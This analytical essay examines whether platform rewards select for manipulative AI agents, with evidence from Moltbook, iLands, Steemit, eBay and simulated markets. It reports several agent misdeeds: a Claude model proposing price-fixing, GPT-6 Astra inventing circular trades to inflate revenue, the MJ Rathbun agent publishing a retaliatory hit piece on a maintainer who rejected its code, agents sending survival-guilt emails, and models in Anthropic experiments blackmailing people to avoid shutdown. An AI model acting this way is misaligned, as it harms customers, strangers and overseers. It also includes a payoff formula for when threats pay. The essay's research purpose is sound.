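The share of attacks reached about 20% on the second day and then settled near 4%. If karma had been making attacks spread, we might expect that share to grow. The decline is weak evidence against selection, because very few agents were posting on the second day and the study covered only nine days. The arrival of thousands of new agents could also have hidden a rise among the older ones.

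### Who was behind the viral posts?

Researchers also disagree about how much of this behaviour came from the agents. Zhang, Mei and colleagues describe a society that formed spontaneously within days, with governments and a lobster religion called Crustafarianism. Li traced six viral phenomena on Moltbook to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, such as irregular posting times. Moltbook's design had encouraged another, and the evidence on the last was mixed. Li also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed.

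Li's argument depends on irregular timing being a sign of human prompting. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret it differently. Of the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their study, 99 acted at irregular intervals, but in bursts far too fast for a person. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. For these accounts, irregular timing suggests a script. Li measured only posts, which may exclude some of this activity, but a script can also publish posts in bursts, as Hackerclaw showed.

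Li also found no relationship between irregular timing and either promotional language or the kind of owner an account had. The timing measure therefore has little independent support beyond the order in which agents returned after the February shutdown. It may identify agents that don't follow a simple schedule without showing whether a person or a program is responsible.

In either case, someone wrote the script or typed the prompt, so the ordinary heartbeat routine doesn't explain the behaviour. Michael Riegler, one of the Simula researchers, says the most prolific manipulators, including TheHackerMan, "were instructed to have this behaviour."

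This weakens Moltbook as an example of manipulation that nobody asked for, but it doesn't rule out selection. An operator might see a manifesto against humanity get thousands of votes and tell their own agent to write one. The reward would change the agent through its operator, much as Facebook's algorithm changed political parties' posts through their media teams. 10a Labs found that karma and engagement were the second most common topic among heavily discussed posts, so operators and agents had many chances to notice what scored well.

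### What would settle the question?

The public archives show what agents posted and how many votes each post received. They don't include persona files, memory files, private prompts or the variants an operator tried and deleted, so they can't show why an agent changed after a popular post.

They also can't show directly whether operators kept the agents that scored best. Among agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped by the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day study. A dropout rate that high could allow a lot of selection, but only if operators abandoned low-scoring agents sooner. Many may simply have lost interest in the site.

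Researchers could still learn more from the existing data by repeating the persona analysis without minting posts and comparing each successful agent with one of the same age that had written similar posts but got few votes. They could also pick a random post for each agent and compare similarity before and after it. If similarity falls as much after a random post as after the best one, votes probably didn't cause the decline.

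On 1 March, Moltbook's new checklist began telling agents to check activity on their own posts. If agents respond to votes they read themselves, their reactions should have become stronger after that. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data from after the change, too little to tell whether reactions became stronger.

A convincing answer would require researchers to assign votes at random. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Muchnik and colleagues did this on a site for people and found that a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. For agents, researchers could use a closed copy of Moltbook, like the one Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built to study false claims. They would start with identical agents and give one group extra votes for flattering posts, another group extra votes for accurate posts, and a third group the same number of extra votes on randomly chosen posts.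 If votes shape behaviour, flattery should increase most in the first group.

An experiment could separate the ways karma might shape agents. In one group, only the human operators would see the votes, and they could edit, copy or delete their agents. In another, the agents would see their votes, but nobody could change their files. Raters who didn't know which group a post came from would judge whether it was manipulative.

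The experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. If 10% of posts are flattering without the reward and 12% with it, detecting the difference would take about 3,800 posts per group, by the formula used earlier for comparing variants. That figure assumes all posts are independent. Posts by the same agent tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher, and running hundreds of agents for a few days would be better than running a handful for months.

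## What do tips, tokens and the need to earn make agents do?

Karma matters only to operators who want attention on Moltbook, while money also attracts operators who have no interest in the site. If a platform bans a spamming account, its karma becomes worthless, but the operator keeps the proceeds of any tokens already sold. Like the criminals with disposable GitHub repositories, these operators have little to lose from getting caught.

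An agent's earnings can also pay for more agents. Suppose an agent costs $7 a month to run. Spamming agents earn $10 a month, honest ones earn $7.50, and operators spend all of this income on running agents of the same kind. In six months, 100 spamming agents grow to about 850, while 100 honest ones grow to about 151. Spamming agents become more common even if no operator compares variants, because each agent's income determines how many copies its operator can afford. Growth would slow once the agents began competing for the same customers.

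In early February 2026, when Moltbook was a few days old, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked in *Import AI 443* what would happen once agents had a currency and people could offer them bounties (Clark, 2026). A week later, token posts had almost completely taken over Moltbook.

### Tokens for posts

The tokens came from mbc-20, a protocol that outside developers adapted from BRC-20, a token system on Bitcoin. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) explains how it worked. An agent posted a line of structured text that named the protocol, an operation such as "mint", a token such as CLAW and an amount such as 100. A program on another website read the post and credited the tokens to the agent. An agent with a linked cryptocurrency wallet could then claim the tokens on a blockchain, where its operator could try to sell them.

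These minting posts make up 57.2% of *MoltNet*'s dataset. Feng and colleagues report that agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February, or about four per second, and that they accounted for 96.0% of all posts that day.

The reward rule made spam the best strategy. Agents received tokens for posting whether or not anyone read the post, so writing something useful earned nothing extra. Posting was also nearly free, because Moltbook didn't charge a transaction fee like the one Bitcoin users pay each time they mint BRC-20 tokens.

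A simple model shows how much spam such a rule can produce. Suppose traders will pay $1,000 in total for a token's entire supply, and ten equally active operators share that supply in proportion to their posts. After N posts in total, one more post earns its operator about $900/N, because it brings in $1,000/N but lowers the value of the operator's earlier tokens by $100/N. If a post costs a tenth of a cent, posting more is worthwhile until N reaches 900,000, when the operators have spent $900 to share $1,000. Halving the cost of a post would double the number of posts.

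Limits on each account don't solve this problem if accounts are easy to create, because an operator who wants more tokens can run more agents. Moltbook's early instructions limited each account to one post every 30 minutes. Under that limit, the minting posts of 9 February would have required at least 7,425 accounts.

Most minting posts went to communities created for them. Two of these, mbc20 and mbc-20, received more than 412,000 posts, nearly all of them token transactions. But Feng and colleagues also found mbc-20 posts in 47 of 160 communities about other subjects.

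This flood is better evidence about operators than about what agents do when left alone. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, mbc-20 spread quickly because operators configured their agents to take part.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues call CLAW minting the clearest case of financial manipulation on Moltbook, based on data that end four days before the peak. They found the same line of text 2,411 times under 136 agent names and suspect that a few operators were responsible. The identical text is weak evidence of coordination, since everyone who mints the same amount of CLAW has to post the same line. Stronger evidence is that the busiest cryptocurrency posters belonged to groups of accounts that a separate analysis had identified as coordinated puppets.

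### When readers' votes pay

Steemit, a blogging site for people, had already tried a different rule. It paid authors in cryptocurrency when other users upvoted their posts. Voters also earned money, and their votes counted for more if they had committed more of the site's currency.

Votes on Steemit were worth money, so people bought them. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) searched for payments whose recipient cast a suspicious vote for the payer's post within seven days. It found 2,939,051, or 16.17% of all transfers on the site. This is a share of payments rather than votes, so it doesn't show how much bought votes affected Steemit's ranking.

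Users could also vote for their own posts instead of using a seller. *A Puff of Steem* (2018), a mathematical analysis of the site's rules, concluded that self-voting was profitable and might make it harder for good posts to rise.

On Steemit, unlike on mbc-20, downvotes reduced an author's income. According to *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), bots that spammed frequently couldn't earn enough to survive, so posting bots evolved to write more meaningful posts and pass for people. The penalty worked against crude spam but favoured bots that were harder to detect. An agent built on a language model can write meaningful, humanlike posts from the start.

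There is much less evidence about tips. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks Moltbook accounts by how often they fall on the shortest path between two other accounts in the site's network. TipJarBot, which let users tip agents in a token called MOLT, ranked twelfth, and an agent that helped others launch tokens was also near the top. Payment services were therefore well connected early on, but the ranking doesn't show how much money was exchanged or whether tips changed what agents wrote.

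### Token scams

Some Moltbook posts were financial scams. *When Agents Talk* found that the largest group of malicious posts, 6.13%, promoted fraudulent trading signals. Only two accounts wrote them, about 100 posts each. Another 3.32%, roughly 112 posts, linked to cryptocurrency scams and came from 112 accounts. One operator may have used a new account for each link, or many agents may have posted one link each.

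We don't know whether anyone lost money. In a preliminary random sample, Zerhoudi and colleagues found little connection between Moltbook posts and real cryptocurrency transactions, some of which took place well before the posts appeared. We also can't tell from the posts whether the agent or its operator thought of the scam.

Simulations of fraud also often leave open whether agents would choose to cheat, because researchers tell them to. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) prompted the "bad buyers" in its simulated marketplace to help dishonest sellers by giving bad products high scores and good products low ones. Such an experiment can still show what happens when agents commit fraud on command.

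### Agents that must pay for their own computing

The agents on iLands had more freedom in how they earned money. The site launched in late July 2026 and lets users create agents with a name, a personality and long-term memory. Each agent has a balance of tokens, which here are computing credits. Thinking, writing and using tools all reduce the balance, and an agent that runs out goes dormant. *iLands launches* (2026), the announcement by PawLogic, the company behind the site, describes this scarcity as "a natural constraint rather than a forced script".

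PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote on X that 1,000 tokens are worth roughly one dollar of computing and that new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. He said agents spend about 230 a day on average, so the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days. By his count, iLands had more than 27,000 agents, and 173 of them were dormant.

The 0.6% dormancy rate doesn't show that the other agents were earning enough to cover their own costs, because many were still new and Tang said the company was paying much of the bill. He also told *Nature* that users bought about 80% of the agents' tokens, according to the business publication Inc. Russia.

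In September, people who had never used iLands began to complain about emails from its agents. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith describes receiving more than a dozen offers from them in three days to do research for around $25. One agent, Leo Ashford, pointed out a myth on Smith's website and presented the correction as a sample of its work.

*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes similar emails sent to the news site 404 Media, such as offers to fact-check an article for $20 or describe footage from exposed surveillance cameras. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, told 404 Media that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Most asked for a donation or offered work for pay.

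Many of these emails were closer to honest persuasion than to fraud, because they identified the sender as an AI agent and offered a specific service. DB Pro, which makes database software, published an offer it had received for a $20 report on its competitors and acknowledged that it couldn't fault the targeting.

In other emails, agents appealed to pity. One offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and told him the payment was vital to its survival, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). This was an exaggeration, since dormant agents keep their records and assets and can become active again.

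The number of emails was a problem even when each one was reasonable. The 40 emails Sebo received could have come from 40 agents that each found his research and wrote to him once. Agents that run on similar models and have the same need for money will often choose the same targets.

### Who decided to send the emails?

Tang apologised to Sebo and said the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration". PawLogic added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed, and said it was still considering rate limits and ways to prevent duplicate emails. Smith had asked the company for comment before publishing his account but got no answer. Co-founder Lijin Chen later said that iLands couldn't guarantee it would stop all malicious conduct, especially when users encouraged it.

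Nobody outside the company appears to have checked its review. If it is accurate, the agents chose to write to strangers and decided what to offer them. But people had created the conditions for this. PawLogic made computing scarce and gave the agents a way to send email, and users created the agents and their personalities.

The operator's role is clearer in an email that the security expert Bruce Schneier published in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). The sender described itself as a Claude agent and said its operator had given it 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It was not allowed to use the operator's identity, forge documents, get around identity checks or claim to be human. If the email is accurate, the operator ordered the agent to earn money and ruled out some kinds of deception, but left the method open.

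Scarcity doesn't make every agent look for customers. PawLogic describes an agent that spent most of its earnings studying architecture, made almost no money and went dormant. Other agents formed a group called Sanctuary to share tokens with those that were running low. When iLands introduced a daily limit on transfers, the group began recording debts to settle later. PawLogic says nobody scripted this behaviour, though it has an interest in making its agents sound independent.

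### How iLands could reinforce what sells

An iLands agent already learns from experience. Its memory records what happened, and successful methods become reusable skills. PawLogic also plans to train the underlying models on the outcomes. If emails about survival bring in money, the habit of sending them could spread from one agent's memory to the weights of a model that many agents share.

Tang argues that payment is a better signal than a benchmark score because it shows that someone valued the work. A person who spends $20 has probably thought more carefully than a person who upvotes a post. But payment doesn't reflect the views of people who received the agent's email and didn't want it.

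Suppose an email costs ten tokens, or one cent. Leaving aside the cost of doing the work, a single $20 sale pays for 2,000 emails. If each recipient spends 20 seconds reading and deleting the message, those emails take up about 11 hours of other people's time. The agent's balance doesn't reflect that time, so a method that annoys almost everyone can still look successful.

iLands' choice of success stories may encourage more emails. On 23 October 2026, the company's *The User-Generated Agent Network* counted 77,508 active agents and featured 20 of them. One was Pip, whose "careful email" to the philosopher Henry Shevlin led to a paid commission. Another was Zack Addy, which had written to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and became the earliest agent in the company's records with verified dollar earnings. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* reports that an agent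 emailed Ord to ask him to pay for its continued existence, which may have been the same email.

iLands doesn't say how many similar emails went unanswered, so users who copy these agents could overestimate how well cold emails work. The featured agents also include Rob, a songwriter that set up a public storefront instead of writing to strangers.

### Deals between simulated businesses

Simulated businesses give researchers a complete record of what each agent knew and did, which iLands doesn't provide. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending-machine business. It searches for wholesalers, emails them and orders stock. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using information about real companies.

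*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines emails between agents that run competing vending machines. In one email, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Google's Gemini 3 Pro that they fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Claude said other operators were already discussing this, and it offered to share supplier contacts. In its recorded reasoning, Claude treated the proposal as a routine task, alongside ordering stock and checking its balance.

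If its claims were true, this email didn't manipulate Gemini, because it gave a real reason, which was that low prices reduced everyone's profits. The harm would fall on customers, who would pay more without seeing the email. So the need to earn can lead to harmful behaviour that a search for manipulative messages would miss.

To detect lies, the researchers had a language model list each email's claims about identity, prices, cash, inventory and past actions, then checked these against the simulator's records. Cash claims needed special treatment because an agent's balance changes throughout the simulated day, so comparing them all with a single recorded balance would have made many honest statements look false.

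*CoffeeBench* (2026) tested newer models in a coffee supply chain that six agents ran for 90 simulated days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned by far the most. But under pressure to meet performance targets, Astra devised circular trades to inflate its revenue or net income.

In a circular trade, one company might sell coffee to another for $100 and buy it back for the same price. Both report $100 in revenue, although no customer has bought any coffee. If the coffee originally cost $60, the first company can also report a $40 profit, even though it has the same coffee and cash as before. Anyone who relied on these figures would overestimate how well the business was doing.

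The researchers set the targets, but Astra came up with the trades. The other company's agent had to agree to them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused. Such a refusal protects less on an open marketplace, where an agent can make the same offer to others until one accepts.

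## When do threats pay?

An agent loses little when flattery or spam fails, because most people who dislike a compliment or an advertisement just ignore it. Threats are riskier because they provoke some people to retaliate. Suppose an agent asks 100 readers for an upvote. If it flatters them, perhaps five upvote and the rest do nothing, so it gains five points. If it threatens them, eight might give in, but 20 others might vote it down, for a net loss of 12 points.

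Threats will rarely raise an agent's score unless the target controls something the agent needs, such as a review or approval of its work, and can't easily retaliate. The main exception is a score that counts every reaction, since even agents with negative karma drew plenty of comments on Moltbook.

### The payoff condition

A threat pays on average if

y × G > (1 − y) × C + p × L.

Here, y is the probability that the target yields, and G is the agent's gain if so. C is what the agent loses by carrying out the threat, which it does only if the target refuses. As in the condition for faking a reputation, p is the chance of punishment and L is the resulting loss.

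Imagine an agent that sells research reports on a marketplace where buyers and sellers rate each other. A buyer gives it one star, and the agent threatens to rate the buyer as a fraud unless the buyer removes the review. Removing the review is worth $40 in future sales, and 30% of buyers give in. Carrying out the threat costs $1. The marketplace has a 5% chance of banning the agent, whose account is worth $100.

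The expected gain is $12 and the expected cost is $5.70 ($0.70 for carrying out the threat and $5 for punishment), so each threat earns $6.30 on average. If the chance of a ban rises to 20%, each threat loses $8.70.

The account's value matters as much as the chance of a ban. With a disposable account worth $2 and a 5% chance of losing it, the threat pays even if only 3% of buyers give in. With the $100 account, about 15% have to give in for the threat to pay.

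### How eBay's sellers retaliated

Until 2008, eBay sellers had a similar power over buyers. After each sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. A seller who received a bad rating could give the buyer one in return. A bad rating could hurt even a buyer who mostly sold things, because eBay's score combined the ratings a person received as a buyer and as a seller. A buyer who had already rated the seller could not respond with another rating.

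*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already left one, but only 51% of the time if not. When both sides left a rating that was negative, neutral or later withdrawn, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with a negative one typically did so within a day.

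Matching bad ratings don't prove retaliation, because a bad transaction can disappoint both sides. But the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means complete agreement. If both sides had only reported their experience, the order of the ratings should have mattered much less.

Anger probably explains some of the retaliation, but Bolton and colleagues also describe two ways it could benefit a seller. Future buyers could see in the seller's history that complaints led to retaliation, which might discourage them from complaining. Also, because eBay removed ratings if both sides agreed, a seller could leave a negative rating and then offer to withdraw it if the buyer withdrew theirs.

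Retaliating against buyers who complain could improve a seller's score without improving the service. Suppose two sellers each disappoint ten buyers and receive positive ratings from 70 others. Seven of the disappointed buyers leave negative ratings for the seller who never retaliates, but only two dare to do so for the seller who does. The first seller has 91% positive ratings and the second has 97%. An operator who copied the better-rated seller would copy the retaliation too.

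### What happened after the reform

In May 2007, eBay began letting buyers also give sellers one to five stars for things like shipping speed. It published only averages of at least ten ratings, so sellers couldn't tell who had complained. But the older ratings remained more prominent, and sellers could still retaliate against those. In January 2008, eBay announced that sellers left retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers. From that May, sellers could leave only positive ratings for buyers.

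Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009. They measured buyers' satisfaction by star ratings, which were anonymous both before and after the reform, so a change in the ratings was more likely to reflect better service than buyers' greater willingness to complain. Satisfaction rose significantly, while sellers didn't leave the site at a higher rate. The researchers conclude that sellers mostly responded to more honest feedback by treating buyers better.

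Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) also found that quality improved, but they attribute 49–77% of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving or losing market share. Different measures and samples may explain part of the disagreement. A seller can lose market share without leaving, and Klein and colleagues' sample overrepresented large sellers. Both studies suggest that removing the power to retaliate helped buyers, although other changes on eBay around that time could have contributed.

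### Extortion by negative review

After the reform, a buyer could still threaten to leave a bad review unless the seller gave a partial refund, and the seller could no longer respond with a negative rating. A seller who expects the review to cost $30 in lost sales has a reason to pay $10, even if the complaint is invented, but paying may invite more demands.

Bolton and colleagues heard about such blackmail in surveys of eBay traders, on the site's feedback forum and at conferences for sellers. These reports are anecdotal and don't show how often extortion happened or succeeded. The researchers considered misconduct by buyers a smaller problem than misconduct by sellers.

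eBay later stopped letting the two sides withdraw ratings by mutual agreement, to prevent bargaining over them. This made it harder for a buyer to post a bad rating and then sell its removal. It did nothing about a buyer who made the demand before posting.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw AI agent called MJ Rathbun tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its work. Shambaugh is a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent had proposed a change on GitHub that it said made one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The project required a human who understood any new code, and he had written up this task as practice for beginners.

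The agent responded by searching Shambaugh's past contributions and publishing a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It then linked to the post under the closed proposal. A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), calls this a "counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

The agent attacked Shambaugh without threatening him first, so he could not have avoided the attack by giving in. But Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes the post as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software by damaging his reputation. Such an attack can also work as a threat to the next maintainer who considers rejecting the agent's code.

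The attack failed to get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain depended too much on the machine and wasn't worth the trouble, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from a human either. But Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of to his account or the full discussion.

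Other targets might have been more likely to yield. Shambaugh had already removed personal information from data brokers' sites, knew how OpenClaw agents worked, and had time to draft a public reply the same day. He believes a similar attack could succeed against someone else, but his case doesn't show how often that would happen.

### Reputation, persona or operator?

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying that the agent had instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. Typical messages to the agent were as short as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running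 for six days after the attack.

The persona file is a plausible explanation for the attack. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or be intimidated. It also included an instruction not to be an asshole, so the file didn't simply call for an attack. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared or changed. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, so something it read there might have influenced the persona, but there is no edit history to confirm this.

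Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack coming eight hours in. A person is unlikely to have done all of this by hand, but the operator could still have sent a short instruction. The operator could also have invented the published persona file.

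Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* points to formulaic sentences on the agent's blog and suggests that the agent had instructions to write about its work whether or not anything interesting had happened. The operator's account supports this. A habit of blogging about every event could help explain why the agent responded publicly to a rejection, but not why its response was so personal.

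Reputation rewards are the weakest of these explanations. The agent was supposed to get code accepted, and its blog gave it an audience, so it had something like a reputation to build. But in *Two Hours of War*, it planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, perhaps appeal to other maintainers, keep contributing and document future incidents, and it didn't mention followers or karma. A language model's stated plans aren't a reliable guide to what caused its behaviour, but there is also no sign that earlier attacks had earned this agent a reward or that the operator had chosen it over less aggressive variants.

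Someone may still have profited from the publicity. A cryptocurrency named RATHBUN appeared one to two hours after the story began spreading on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected to the agent probably created it. But an operator who held such a coin from the start could profit from an attack even if the target refused to yield.

### Very little evidence of selection

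There is almost no direct evidence that platform rewards have selected for threats among AI agents. The matplotlib attack is a single case, and the agent was trying to complete an assigned task. Anthropic's blackmail experiments tested threats made to avoid a shutdown, not to gain platform rewards. Shambaugh recounts that the models threatened to reveal extramarital affairs, in scenarios that Anthropic itself called contrived and extremely unlikely.

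An agent can make a threat the first time it needs to get past an obstacle, even without any selection for threats. On eBay, retaliation protected sellers' ratings, but the studies didn't examine whether successful sellers taught others to retaliate.

AI agents could still make threats worthwhile in more cases. An agent can search through a target's past in minutes, and an anonymous operator with disposable accounts risks little. Selection for threats seems most likely on a marketplace where agents and customers can rate each other and operators copy the best-rated sellers. An operator there might notice that one variant receives fewer complaints without reading the threats that kept customers quiet.

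## Which scores and platform rules reward less manipulation?

eBay reduced retaliation by changing who could rate whom, without judging any individual rating. Platforms for agents could also change what a score counts, who sees it or how often an agent may act. But no score captures everything that a platform values, and a result from economics shows when rewarding only the measurable part does more harm than good.

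### When a score misses part of the work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks. One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker divides limited attention among tasks, so rewarding one task also encourages the worker to neglect the others.

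An agent might have ten units of computing a day to split between checking facts and writing posts. Suppose its value to readers is the units spent on checking times the units spent on writing, so unchecked posts are worthless. If no score is at stake, the operator can tell the agent to split its effort evenly, for a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If the score counts only posts, the best-scoring variant of the agent spends everything on writing, for a value of 0 × 10 = 0. If that variant earns enough to buy four more units, it spends those on writing too, and the value is still 0 × 14 = 0.

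Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in such a case the best contract of the kind they study is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The result depends on the unmeasured work being essential. Suppose instead that the values of checking and writing simply added up, with a unit of checking worth 1.2 and a unit of writing worth 1. Ten units of work done without a bonus would then be worth at most 12, while 14 units of writing done for a bonus would be worth 14.

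The worker must also be willing to do some work without a bonus. An agent that runs on a schedule easily meets this condition, although its operator may switch it off if it earns nothing.

The paper suggests two other remedies. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For example, one agent could write posts for karma while a second checks them without earning any. An employer can also restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected one. For example, a limit on posts means agents can use spare computing only for better posts or more accounts.

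### Asking users what they want

A platform can ask people whether they want to see more posts like the one they just read, and rank posts by their answers instead of their reactions. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets from their Twitter audit. Each participant rated roughly 20 tweets. A tweet got 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and the ten with the highest scores made up the participant's new feed. These feeds contained less anger, sadness and partisan hostility than Twitter's own ranking.

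Much of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side barely changed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more of their own side. This was an exploratory analysis of a small pool of tweets, and nobody used the new feeds.

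Asking people should work against tricks they react to but dislike, such as guilt-tripping. It probably won't work against flattery, since people in the flattery experiments also rated flattering replies higher when asked. An agent could urge its followers to answer "yes", or its operator could answer from fake accounts. Surveying users at random would limit the effect of fake accounts, because 100 of them among 100,000 users would receive only about 0.1% of the questions.

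### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking rewards posts that appeal to groups with opposing views. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In its basic form, the model behind it predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here, μ is the average rating, iᵤ is the rater's general generosity, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The model infers viewpoints from who rates what, without knowing anyone's party. The remaining term, iₙ, is approval that a shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and X shows a note if its iₙ is high enough.

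Let the average be 0.4, and let all raters be equally generous, with viewpoints of either 1 or −1. A partisan note gets a rating of 1 from 90 people on one side and 0 from ten on the other, for an average of 0.9. The model explains these ratings with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.1. A second note gets 0.8 from everyone, so its fₙ is 0 and its iₙ is 0.4. The second note wins despite its lower average. (The real model also pulls its estimates toward zero, which matters most for notes with few ratings.)

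An operator could game a score that requires approval from opposing camps by running two groups of accounts, having them rate like those camps for a few weeks, and then having both approve the same note. That takes more work than buying votes from one camp. An easier method is to write something that appeals to both camps, as flattery or a scam unrelated to politics can.

Such a model could infer little about viewpoints on Moltbook, because it relies on disagreement. When Zerhoudi and colleagues classified how comments on the platform related to earlier messages, only 0.01% of the relations were conflicts.

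### Trials on real feeds

Two field experiments used browser extensions to change what people saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of Americans for a week before the 2024 election. The study, later published in *Science*, had 1,256 participants. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change significantly affected likes, reposts or time on the site.

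Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, with 9,386 participants. Together, the rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Only two had significant effects of their own:

- Moving up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, while moving down insults and outrage, reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations.
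- Adding news from credible and politically varied sources reduced it by 0.044.

Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to Community Notes, had no significant effect on polarisation and reduced time spent on X. It replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were expected to value, based on a language model's predictions rather than actual votes.

The five rankings had little effect on engagement. On average, they reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes.

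Both trials show that a platform can demote hostile content without users spending much less time there. They provide less evidence about manipulation, because they measured readers' attitudes and left the incentives of people who post almost unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed everyone's feed and people who post adapted. But agents could also adapt by imitating whatever the classifier rewards, such as by opening every sales pitch with a sympathetic sentence if it rewards compassion.

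### Six changes to a simulated network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested their changes on 500 simulated users. GPT-4o-mini generated each user's posts, reposts and follows, using a profile based on an American election survey. The table shows averages from five runs.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
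| Chronological order | 56 | Extreme views more closely linked to influence |
| Fewer highly reposted posts | 132 | Little change |
| More posts by political opponents | 188 | Little change |
| More posts with empathy and reasoning | 168 | Extreme views less closely linked to influence; slightly more follows across party lines |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | More follows and reposts |
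| Hidden biographies | 192 | Little change |

Chronological order spread attention most evenly because early popularity no longer made a post more visible. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may have gained influence because they stood out more in an unfiltered feed. An agent could also exploit chronological order by posting constantly, so the rule works only with a limit on posts.

Hiding the counts removed a signal that the simulated users had relied on to choose whom to follow, so they became less selective. Bought followers would impress fewer readers, but bought votes would still help if the platform kept using them to rank posts. Operators could also keep selecting agents by score unless the platform hid it from them too. If it did, they might select by sales or replies instead.

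Larooij and Törnberg treat these effects as upper bounds because they made the changes unrealistically strong. But the four changes to the ranking affected only half of each feed, the posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The link between extreme views and followers was also already weak before the changes, with an average correlation of 0.11, so there was little to reduce.

A bigger limitation is that none of the simulated users had a reason to game the rules. The simulation left out people who use AI to make content that "just seeks to maximize attention", which Törnberg says many already do (quoted in Tangermann, 2025, *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot*).

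*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) offers some support for simulations of this kind. It used 13,835 agents to test ways to increase engagement with verified news, and moving news up the feed worked best. Adding news alone had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable human experiment. But one match about news is little reason to trust simulations of manipulation. Simulated agents may be a better model of Moltbook, whose users are also agents, but only if both sets of agents run on similar models and instructions.

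### Delayed scores and downvotes

A platform can wait before counting reactions, which gives people time to discover a false claim or regret a purchase. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In tests on the companion app Chai, the scoring model that produced the longest conversations kept the fewest users after 30 days, so ranking the models by 30-day retention would have put a different one first.

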